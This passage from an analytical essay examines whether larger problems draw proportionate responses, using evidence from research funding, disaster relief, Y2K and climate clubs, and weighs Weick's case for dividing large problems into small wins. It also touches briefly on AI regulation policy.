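Some critics think overreaction is the greater danger. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists and argues that if even a Nobel laureate could be so wrong, politicians, who know less, shouldn't impose sweeping rules. Hinton now says that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and that he had underestimated how much else radiologists do. Sacks has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Small competitors would find risk reports and embedded evaluators harder to afford.

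A 2026 White House framework reflects this view. It would create no new regulators and would override state laws on AI (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). The unilateralist's curse offers some support for overriding state laws. If each of 50 states had a 5% chance of passing a harmful law that companies had to follow nationwide, the chance that at least one did so would be 92%. But a harmful law, unlike the publication of a model, can be reversed. And if a single federal rule is too weak, no state can make up for it. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want states to remain free to go further on the most advanced models.

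Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's abilities more often than they have overestimated them, which weakens the argument from failed predictions. The argument is also stronger against some rules than others. A ban on using AI to read scans would have depended on Hinton's prediction being right. A rule that makes companies test each model and hold back the ones that fail needs tests that work, but it doesn't require anyone to know how fast AI will improve.

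## Do larger problems also attract larger and better responses?

There are good reasons to expect large problems to get better responses than small ones. One is that many solutions have high fixed costs. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop, however many people use it, and is worth $10,000 to each patient. For a disease with 20,000 patients, the drug is worth $200 million in total, so nobody will develop it. For a disease with 2 million patients, it is worth $20 billion. The US Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983 because companies were neglecting rare diseases for this reason.

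Large problems can also attract more money and talent. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn estimated that a 1% larger potential market for a type of drug brings 4–6% more new drugs. Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2015) estimated an increase of only 0.23%. Both estimates imply that larger markets get more drugs, but they are too far apart to show whether the number of new drugs keeps pace with the market. Market size also depends on how many people can pay, so a larger market doesn't necessarily mean more suffering.

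Finally, disasters can make reform politically possible. After a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the Dutch spent decades building much stronger sea defences. Engineers had warned before the flood that the dikes were too low, but the major improvements came only after it.

Ribbonfarm's *What is the Largest Collective Action, Ever?* argues that people's capacity for large collective action has generally grown since the Stone Age. It also suggests measuring this capacity instead of the size of problems, because anyone can define a problem broadly enough to make it look unmanageable. That warning is fair, but the essay has no data on how well people handled problems of different sizes.

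### Research funding and disease

Some of the best data on response elasticity come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. In *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021) compared NIH spending on 46 diseases with the harm each did in the United States, measured in years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. In 2019 the elasticity was 0.55, so a disease that did ten times as much harm got about 3.5 times as much money.

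An elasticity of 0.55 could be reasonable, because a clinical trial costs about the same whether 100,000 people have the disease or a million do. But harm explained only 29% of the variation in funding. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* reports a similar figure, 31%, for 38 disease categories in 2017.

*The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) found a much weaker link, with none of its five measures of harm explaining more than about 5% of the variation in funding across 26 diseases in 2019. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the measurement scale. Ballreich and colleagues used logarithms, while Carter and Gevorkian compared raw shares of the money, which gave a few diseases with very large budgets much more influence on the result. Logarithms are better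 for measuring elasticity, but the raw shares show how far the NIH is from dividing its money in proportion to harm.

Funding also seemed to follow changes in harm poorly. Between 2008 and 2019, the share of harm due to drug use disorders rose by 58%, while funding for them rose by 25%. The share due to Alzheimer's disease and other dementias rose by 4%, while their funding rose by 352%, largely because Congress had decided to spend more on them. When Ballreich and colleagues controlled for past funding, the effect of current harm was no longer statistically significant. The estimate was still 0.55, but its margin of error had more than tripled, probably because most diseases did similar amounts of harm in both years. The result is therefore compatible with both no response and a fully proportional one.

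A worldwide study suggests that research responds quickly to a sudden threat and hardly at all to a gradual change. *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) linked 8.6 million research papers to 16 categories of disease. Between 1999 and 2019, the pattern of research came to match the pattern of harm much better, but only because the harm shifted, while each category's share of research barely changed. When COVID-19 arrived, the share of harm due to respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 8% in 2019 to 16% in 2021, and their share of research rose from 3% to at least 12%. This implies an elasticity of about 2, though part of the rise in research made up for earlier neglect.

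The large response to COVID-19 included a great deal of waste and some of the most useful medical research in years. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration found in 2021 that only about 5% of the treatment groups in COVID-19 drug trials belonged to trials that were randomised and large enough to give a useful answer. But one British trial, RECOVERY, showed within months that a cheap steroid cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

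### Disaster relief

Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* uses a much larger sample, 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19% of them. Ten times as many deaths raised the chance of relief by about 10 percentage points, for example from 19% to 29%. That is an elasticity of about 0.18 for the chance of receiving any relief. The study didn't examine how much the office spent.

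The simple averages show a stronger link. *Natural Disasters, Economic Development, and Humanitarian Aid* (Strömberg, 2007) reports that the office helped after 11% of disasters with fewer than 100 deaths, 30% of those with 100 to 1,000, and 60% of those with more. Part of the difference arises because deadlier disasters also tend to injure more people or leave more homeless.

Relief also depended on what else was in the news. In 1998 a storm killed 250 people in India, American television covered it, and the victims got US relief. A similar storm a year later killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks didn't cover the storm, and the US sent no relief. Two storms are weak evidence, so Eisensee and Strömberg compared disasters during the Olympic Games with disasters at other times. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people to have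 the same chance of relief. Since the Games have nothing to do with how much help victims need, this is good evidence that news coverage affects relief.

The type of disaster mattered even more. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that about 39,000 people would have to die in a food shortage for it to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person. That ratio is very uncertain, because it rests on only 38 food shortages and deaths have a weak effect on coverage in their model. But the bias itself is clear. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 466 news sources in 123 countries and also found that coverage rose with deaths but favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods and droughts.

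Estimates of how much money follows a disaster vary widely. *Foreign Aid in the Aftermath of Large Natural Disasters* describes one study in which aid eventually covered 73% of hurricane damage in developing countries, and another in which aid hardly rose after climatic disasters.

The United Nations publishes how much money it asks for in each emergency and how much donors give. Donors gave about 65% of the roughly $13 billion it requested in 2013 and about 45% of the roughly $57 billion it requested in 2023. The elasticity of donations with respect to requests is therefore about 0.75, meaning that donations grew a lot but more slowly than requests. But the size of a particular appeal is a poor guide to how well donors fund it. The appeals for Yemen in 2019, Ukraine in 2022 and Syria in 2024 each asked for about $4 billion. Donors gave nearly 90% for Yemen and Ukraine, but only a little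 over a third for Syria. Appeals are requests by agencies that want funding, so they may overstate or understate what people need.

A generous response can still be a poor one. Donors gave more than $7,000 per person affected by the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, compared with about $3 per person affected by floods in Bangladesh that year. The Tsunami Evaluation Coalition, a group set up by aid organisations, found that agencies had more money than they could use well and competed to spend it.

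### Why voters get relief instead of preparation

Relief comes after the harm, but for a risk such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war, it matters more whether governments act beforehand, and they often have little political reason to. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in more than 3,000 US counties from 1988 to 2004. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points, while spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, produced no measurable gain.

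Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle. Flood defences keep working after that, though they wear out and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Allowing for both, Healy and Malhotra estimated the total value of each dollar at about $15.

Given the estimate's standard error, the saving in one cycle could plausibly be from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average, and the next project might do less good than those the government had already chosen. But even the low end would make preparedness worth paying for.

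Federal spending followed the same pattern as the votes. According to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), only 3% of US disaster spending from 1985 to 2010 went to preparedness. In Healy and Malhotra's data, a county with 1% more damage received about 0.07% more relief spending but no significant increase in preparedness spending. These elasticities are rough because the researchers added one to each amount before taking logarithms, which distorts small amounts.

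The results don't clearly support the obvious explanation, that voters are shortsighted. Healy and Malhotra found much the same pattern when they looked only at spending in the year before an election. They suggest the pattern arises because relief mostly reaches individuals as payments, while preparedness is usually a public good. A farmer who gets a cheque for a ruined crop knows who sent it, but a household protected by a levee may not know it was ever in danger.

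The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that voters do want preparedness. WashU reports that people who oppose it tend to lack information about its advantages. These findings may be consistent with the election results, because people can value preparedness when someone describes it to them and still not notice when a president pays for it. If so, better publicity might change politicians' incentives.

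### Did past societies learn from disasters?

Over centuries, a society might learn from the disasters it survives. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, used radiocarbon dates to trace population sizes in 16 regions over 30,000 years. More people leave more remains, so a long dip in the number of dated remains suggests that the population shrank. They found 154 downturns, half of them lasting at least 98 years. Populations shrank less and recovered more fully where downturns were more frequent.

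The way they measured frequency makes this result hard to interpret. They numbered each region's downturns in order and divided each number by the length of that downturn. A region's fourth downturn scores 80 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 8 if it lasted 500. Short downturns therefore count as more frequent, and they may also be shallower because the population had less time to shrink. This could produce at least part of the pattern even if nobody learned anything.

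Survivorship bias is another problem, since a population that dies out in its first downturn can't have a second. Even if the finding is right, it concerns how often disasters happened, not how large they were. The finding would fit Weick's view that people cope better with what they have practised.

In *Navigating polycrisis*, historians working with Seshat, a databank of past societies, compared crises directly and found that similar shocks had very different results (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023). For example, England and France had much the same climate between 1789 and 1870, but France had several revolutions while England had reforms. The historians argue that a society is more likely to break down if living standards are falling, too many ambitious people are competing for power, and the state is short of money.

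In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) examined 168 crises and found that their consequences, such as civil war, epidemics or constitutional reform, were largely unpredictable and uncorrelated with one another. SUERF's *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, by members of the same group, says that the vast majority of the crises they studied ended very badly. This doesn't show that most large shocks end badly, because a government that stores enough grain to get through a drought may leave no crisis for historians to record.

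### How solved problems disappear

The same thing happens with present-day problems. Suppose there have been 100 problems, 20 large and 80 small, and people solved 70% of each kind. If everyone forgot the solved ones, only 30 unsolved problems would remain, and people would seem equally bad at solving large and small ones. They would seem worse at large problems only if successes were forgotten more often, relative to failures, for large problems than for small ones.

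This is plausible. An unsolved large problem stays in the news for years, while few people hear about a disaster that didn't happen. People know about small problems mostly from their own lives, where they may remember successes and failures about equally well. In the table, they remember every large failure, one in seven large successes, and a quarter of all small problems:

| | Large problems | Small problems |
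|---|---|---|
| All cases | 20 | 80 |
| Solved | 14 | 56 |
| Unsolved | 6 | 24 |
| Solved cases that people remember | 2 | 14 |
| Unsolved cases that people remember | 6 | 6 |
| True success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Apparent success rate | 25% | 70% |

In general, if *s* is the true success rate and people remember a share *p* of successes and *q* of failures, the apparent success rate is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + (1-s)q}$$

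This equals *s* only when *p* and *q* are the same. The bias can also run the other way. Books about cooperation repeatedly discuss a few large successes, such as the Montreal Protocol, and rarely mention small failures. If people remembered all 14 large successes and only two of the large failures, the apparent success rate would be 88%.

A complete record wouldn't remove every bias, because people may judge a problem's size by the harm it finally did. Suppose they therefore count 10 of the 14 large problems that people solved as small. People would then appear to have solved four of 10 large problems (40%) and 66 of 90 small ones (73%).

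### The Y2K problem

The Y2K computer problem may be a real example. To save memory, many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. A bank's computer might then calculate interest for minus 99 years. Organisations around the world spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion finding and fixing these faults, including about $100 billion in the United States.

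Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Ground computers for some American spy satellites failed for a few days. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, got the ages of more than 150 pregnant women wrong and so miscalculated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But power, banking and air travel kept working, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was unnecessary. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less than the United States or Britain and had few serious failures. Many small businesses did nothing and were also fine. On this view, organisations could have repaired their most important systems and waited to see whether the rest broke.

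Martyn Thomas, a computer scientist who had consulted on the problem, replied that engineers found and fixed many faults that would have caused serious failures. Countries that started late may have avoided serious failures partly by free riding, since they could use software that American companies had already corrected. Some of them also relied less on computers.

Both sides are probably right about different systems. The experience of countries that did little is good evidence that checking every office machine was a waste, but it doesn't show that large banks could safely have left their old programs alone. Nobody knows how much of the money went to each kind of system.

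People did not neglect Y2K. They either dealt with a real danger almost perfectly or did too much about an exaggerated one. A response was also unusually easy to organise, because the deadline was fixed, engineers could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward, and a company that ignored the problem risked its own business.

### What would an unbiased sample need?

Researchers could avoid much of the bias by choosing problems from lists made before anyone knew how they would turn out. They might take every threat in old government risk registers, record how large experts thought each one was at the time, and follow them all for, say, 20 years, including those that came to nothing. A list from 1998 would have included Y2K as a large problem, whatever people thought of it later.

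To avoid outcome bias, the people who score the decisions shouldn't know how each case ended. The researchers would also need to estimate what would have happened without a response, since a threat that never materialised may have been harmless from the start. The registers would still leave out dangers that nobody had noticed.

Good records of small problems are just as important. Eisensee and Strömberg's database is better than most because it includes some disasters that killed only one person. But about 30% of its entries lack a death toll, and Eisensee and Strömberg point out that relief workers often collect these figures, so a disaster that nobody responded to is more likely to lack one.

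The hardest requirement to meet is having enough cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 50%, researchers would need about 90 large problems and 90 small ones. They could easily find 90 floods or disease outbreaks of each size, but there have not been 90 threats on the scale of COVID-19 or the Cuban missile crisis.

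## Does dividing a large problem into smaller ones help?

Weick's remedy of dividing large problems into small ones is easier to test than his thesis because people can try the remedy on problems of any size.

### What counts as a small win?

Weick defines a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". Getting one city to treat its sewage would count, but promising to clean up every river wouldn't. He thought one win makes the next easier. Allies join and bring new solutions, resources go to people who succeed, and opponents often don't bother to fight something small. Each win is also a small experiment that shows where the resistance is. Nobody can plan the whole series in advance, because each win changes the situation, and the next problem people can solve is often not the next logical step.

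In one of Weick's cases, William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, had a mandate to clean up the whole environment. He began by using an old law to sue five cities over water pollution, and the quick results gave the agency credibility. But Congress also passed sweeping laws on clean air in 1970 and clean water in 1972, so it is hard to say how much the small start contributed. Weick also notes that American feminists had more success removing sexist language than passing the Equal Rights Amendment. This shows that the smaller goal was easier, but changing the language didn't give women the legal protection they wanted from the amendment.

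Another case, a strike by astronauts in 1973, is probably a myth. Weick writes that they cut off communications for 12 hours because mission control had given them too much to do. He places this on Apollo 13, which flew in 1970, but the crew was that of Skylab 4, and its members later denied striking.

His best evidence is a study of five DuPont rayon plants by the economist Samuel Hollander. At one plant, the cost of a pound of rayon fell from 53.51 cents in 1929 to 17.55 cents in 1951. Minor technical changes, such as introducing forklift trucks, mattered more than major ones at four of the five plants. But the minor improvements had almost stopped 10 to 15 years after a major change, so small wins may depend on an occasional large one.

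### Experiments on subgoals

*A Field Experiment on Subgoal Framing to Boost Volunteering* (Rai, Sharif and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test of dividing a goal. It took place at Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. Volunteers promise to give 200 hours within a year, but fewer than 5% of those who had been there for a year had done so. The researchers randomly assigned 9,108 volunteers to three groups and sent each volunteer six emails over 12 weeks. The emails encouraged one group to volunteer four hours every week, another eight hours every two weeks, and a control group "some hours every week".

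Both subgoals raised volunteering by about 8%, or about four minutes a week on top of an average of 45. This gain was small, but worth having because the emails cost almost nothing. A volunteer needs about 230 minutes a week to reach 200 hours in a year, so the average volunteer went from 19% of the necessary pace to 21%. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the 12 weeks after the emails stopped.

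The order of the parts may matter too. Brown and Lahey (2014), in *Small Victories*, gave 91 people 30 minutes to retype 150 strings of random characters, arranged in five columns. When the columns went from shortest to longest, 71% finished, compared with 58% when the columns were equal and 48% when they went from longest to shortest. An early success seems to help, but with about 30 people in each group, the evidence for the difference in completion rates is weak. The experiment did not test whether dividing the task helped, because everyone had five columns.

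Subgoals can reduce effort. Rai and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people relaxed after reaching a subgoal, and others in which people who missed one gave up. They found no overall harm from complacency among the volunteers, but this was a weak test because few of them reached their subgoals. Rigid subgoals can also make people quit. In an online experiment by Nafziger and Koch, people did more work with daily goals than with weekly ones. But when the researchers also enforced a minimum amount of work each day, so many people dropped out that average performance fell.

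In all these experiments, one person does a simple task in which every hour or line counts equally. They are good evidence that dividing a goal can help people get started, but they don't show that small wins add up to a solution when other people resist or the problem changes.

### Small wins in public policy

In *Small wins for grand challenges*, Bours, Wanzenböck and Frenken examined 17 regional initiatives to remove plastic pollution in the Netherlands. Local successes reinforced one another, as Weick expected, but they were generally too weak to change established practices. Institutional barriers were the hardest to overcome, and the initiatives had little support from government policy.

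Katrien Termeer, a professor at Wageningen University and a leading advocate of small wins, reports similar difficulties in the move towards a circular economy, which reuses materials instead of discarding them. She found that most small wins were new technologies and that few policies helped them spread. But some do spread. Resource (2026), the university's magazine, describes Ruud Zanders, a Dutch poultry farmer who feeds his laying hens only leftovers from other production and now has imitators abroad.

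It is also hard to tell whether such a policy is working. Termeer and Dewulf (2019), in *A small wins framework to overcome the evaluation paradox*, propose evaluating progress on wicked problems through small wins, and accept that this will disappoint people who expect rapid and comprehensive solutions. Their approach is reasonable for a problem that nobody can fully solve. But if evaluators count only wins, a policy can look successful while the problem grows faster than the wins do.

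*Beyond Pilots and Policy Labs* (Tsekouras, 2026) examines how small experiments can accumulate in innovation programmes in Slovenia, Sweden, the Netherlands and Denmark. The programmes shared several features, including organisations that connected the participants, regular monitoring, and coordination between central and local government. If small wins need these features to add up, someone still has to manage the large problem. None of these studies compared small wins with a single ambitious programme for the same problem, so they can't show which works better.

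### When can people safely divide a problem?

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave the classic answer in a 1962 article, which he later included in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996). He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so each watch takes 111 assemblies.

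Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. With a chance *p* of interruption, the average number of steps needed to complete an assembly of *n* parts is

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}$$

Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps per assembly, or 1,170 per watch, so Hora is about 2,000 times as fast. Simon put the ratio at 4,000, but MIT course notes credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing that he was off by a factor of two.

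Hora's method works only because finished units hold together. A new government can repeal a small environmental rule before anyone builds on it, and campaigners then have to start again, as Tempus did.

Dividing a problem also requires what Simon called near-decomposability. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* explains this as stronger interactions within the parts of a system than between them. Each part then behaves almost independently over a short period.

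For example, suppose two cities are fighting an outbreak, and each has to test people and trace their contacts. Testers and tracers in the same city have ten questions to settle with each other every week, because tracers need to know who tested positive. Every other pair, such as the testers in the two cities, has only one. A health minister can divide the work between two teams in either of these ways:

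| Division | Questions settled within a team | Questions between teams |
|---|---|---|
| One team for each city | 20 | 4 |
| One team for testing, one for tracing | 2 | 22 |

Dividing the work by city succeeds because the teams can work mostly independently, while dividing it by task fails even with teams of the same size and the same total amount of work.

Sometimes the obvious way to divide a problem fails because solving one part makes another worse. Suppose two rival countries each face 100 units of threat. Each year, each buys enough weapons to remove the threat it faces, but those weapons create a new threat to the other. If the new threat is 10% of the threat removed, as might happen with fortifications on the border, the threat to each country falls from 100 to 10 and then to 1. If it is 110%, as might happen with missiles that could destroy the other side's forces in a surprise attack,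 the threat rises to 110 and then to 121. In the second case, both countries become less safe even though each solves its own part of the problem, and they would do better to negotiate a limit on weapons.

### Polycentric governance

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority of different sizes each make their own rules for what they can handle and cooperate on the rest. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues compared American police departments and found that the best size depended on the task. Large departments did not consistently do better than small ones at direct services such as patrols, but large organisations had an advantage in running crime laboratories.

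Her best-known evidence concerns commons, resources such as pastures and fisheries that many people share and can ruin by overuse. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had looked after such resources for centuries without private ownership or central government control. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and neighbours could easily check that it was followed.

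Ostrom found that lasting commons tended to have clear boundaries, rules that users helped to make, monitoring, and penalties that started mild and increased for repeat offenders. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies of her principles and found that the evidence supported them well. Their review is much stronger evidence than a few success stories, though researchers may still be more likely to study commons that have survived.

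The larger difficulty is that these communities were small. The main cases in her book had between 50 and 15,000 people, who depended on the resource and could often see what their neighbours were doing. No community can stop outsiders from polluting the atmosphere, and a farmer in Törbel gains very little from cutting emissions. Ostrom argued in 2009 that cities and households should act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty, because they would benefit from lower fuel bills and cleaner air. She accepted that some emissions would move to places with weaker rules. Her argument is sound for measures that pay for themselves locally, but it gives little reason to expect cities and households to adopt the expensive ones.

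### Climate clubs

A small group of countries could make expensive measures worthwhile by penalising outsiders. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed that members charge at least an agreed price for each ton of carbon dioxide and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff rate would be the same however much carbon was emitted in making a product, because its purpose is to make countries join.

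Nordhaus calculated what the United States would gain or lose by joining a club with a carbon price of $25 if all other rich countries had joined. It would lose $8.2 billion a year without a tariff but gain $44.1 billion with a 4% tariff, partly by avoiding other members' tariffs and partly by collecting its own.

He then simulated 44 versions of the club with a model that divides the world into 15 regions. No region joined any club that had no tariff. The results with tariffs of 1% to 10% depended on the carbon price:

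| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if every region joined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Every region joins at tariffs of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Every region joins at tariffs of about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the possible gain at tariffs of 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Little gain except at the highest tariffs |

The last row suggests that higher stakes don't necessarily bring a better response. Nordhaus set the target carbon price equal to the damage each ton does, so the $100 club faces the most serious version of the problem. At medium tariffs, the average carbon price that countries charged was lower with a target of $100 than with a target of $50. The cost of joining rises steeply with the target, but the penalty for staying out doesn't, so most regions prefer to pay the tariff.

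The model's assumptions about how a club would start are also optimistic. Even as the only member, the United States would gain $23 billion a year with a 2% tariff, because in the model tariffs benefit the country that imposes them and nobody retaliates. Real trading partners probably would retaliate. Nordhaus wants to change trade law to forbid this, but the countries facing the tariffs would have to agree. He warns of the danger to world trade and presents the club as an extended example rather than a specific treaty proposal.

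A newer model supports the basic idea. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour 2025) estimates that a club like this could achieve 33–68% of what the best possible global carbon price would. Taxing imports based on the carbon emitted in making them, without using the tax to penalize countries for staying out of the club, would achieve only 3.4%. The European Union's new carbon charge is closer to this second policy. No group of countries has tried Nordhaus's version. The G7 launched a forum called the Climate Club in 2022, but it has no common carbon price and no penalties for outsiders.

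### Where small steps fall short

Some problems have a threshold, below which effort achieves much less. Suppose each person with a virus infects 2.5 others, and each new measure cuts that number by 15%. After five measures, each person still infects 1.1 others, so the outbreak keeps growing. A sixth lowers the number to 0.94, and the outbreak shrinks. A government satisfied with the first five measures might stop too soon, although those measures would still have slowed the spread and given hospitals more time. Small steps are much less useful when partial success achieves nothing, as when an asteroid is pushed but still hits the Earth.

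Solving a weakest-link problem requires every party, so a coalition of the willing can start the work but can't finish it. The smallpox campaign succeeded country by country, and each country that eliminated the disease freed money and staff for the rest. But as long as the virus was spreading anywhere, travellers could carry it back to countries that had eliminated it, as one did to Yugoslavia in 1972. Small wins against such a problem therefore need someone responsible for the last and hardest places.

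Early wins can also reduce support for larger measures. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a cheap measure that enrolled households in green electricity by default. This was apparently because it gave them false hope of an easy solution. When the researchers explained how little it would achieve, support for the tax recovered. Campaigners may therefore avoid complacency by being honest about how small a win is.

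The most serious objection to dividing a problem is that some dangers allow no second try. Weick treats small wins as experiments, and thinks their failures do little harm because they are small too. But a small step can still risk an irreversible catastrophe. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone who judges each step separately might approve them all without noticing the combined risk.

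Dividing the problem can still help if people use the early steps to learn about the later ones. Engineers can test a reactor's cooling system before they load the fuel, and governments can rehearse a response to a pandemic. Amodei has a similar purpose in proposing that AI companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This works only if the tests can reveal the danger and someone has the authority to stop the work.

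### Does a smaller problem bring action or only comfort?

Before their field experiment, Rai and colleagues showed 900 people pairs of the emails and asked how they would react. Compared with the control email, people expected the subgoals to increase their confidence and commitment and to reduce procrastination, by 0.3 to 0.8 standard deviations. In the field experiment, the subgoals increased volunteering by only 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations. The figures aren't directly comparable, since people who see two emails side by side tend to notice the differences. But they suggest that dividing a goal affects how manageable it seems far more than how much work people do.

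People also don't always choose the approach that works best. When Brown and Lahey let 70 other people choose the order of their columns, only 16 chose shortest to longest, the order that had worked best in the first experiment.

So making a problem seem smaller is most likely to help when it gets someone to start a specific task they otherwise wouldn't have. If it only makes people feel better, it may do harm by removing a reason to act. But Weick expected small wins to motivate people who had given up, by showing them that they could achieve something.

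Some of the strongest criticism of small steps came before Weick's paper. Starbuck (1983) argued in *Organizations as Action Generators* that organisations already prefer small changes that make sense to their top managers, and so change too little. If so, advice to think small may encourage this mistake. Weick can reply that he wanted people to choose small changes that build on one another, but he gave no way to tell, when choosing a change, whether later ones will build on it.

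The political scientist Paul Schulman argued in 1975 that some policies need a large commitment from the beginning. His main example was the American space programme. Half the money for a Moon landing would not have put anyone on the Moon, so Congress couldn't start with a small version and expand it if people liked the result.

The engineers did divide the work, however. The Mercury flights tested whether a person could work in orbit, the Gemini crews practised joining two spacecraft, and Apollo 8 circled the Moon without landing. Each flight was complete in itself and gave NASA knowledge it needed for the next. NASA could work in small steps because the government had already committed to the whole problem.
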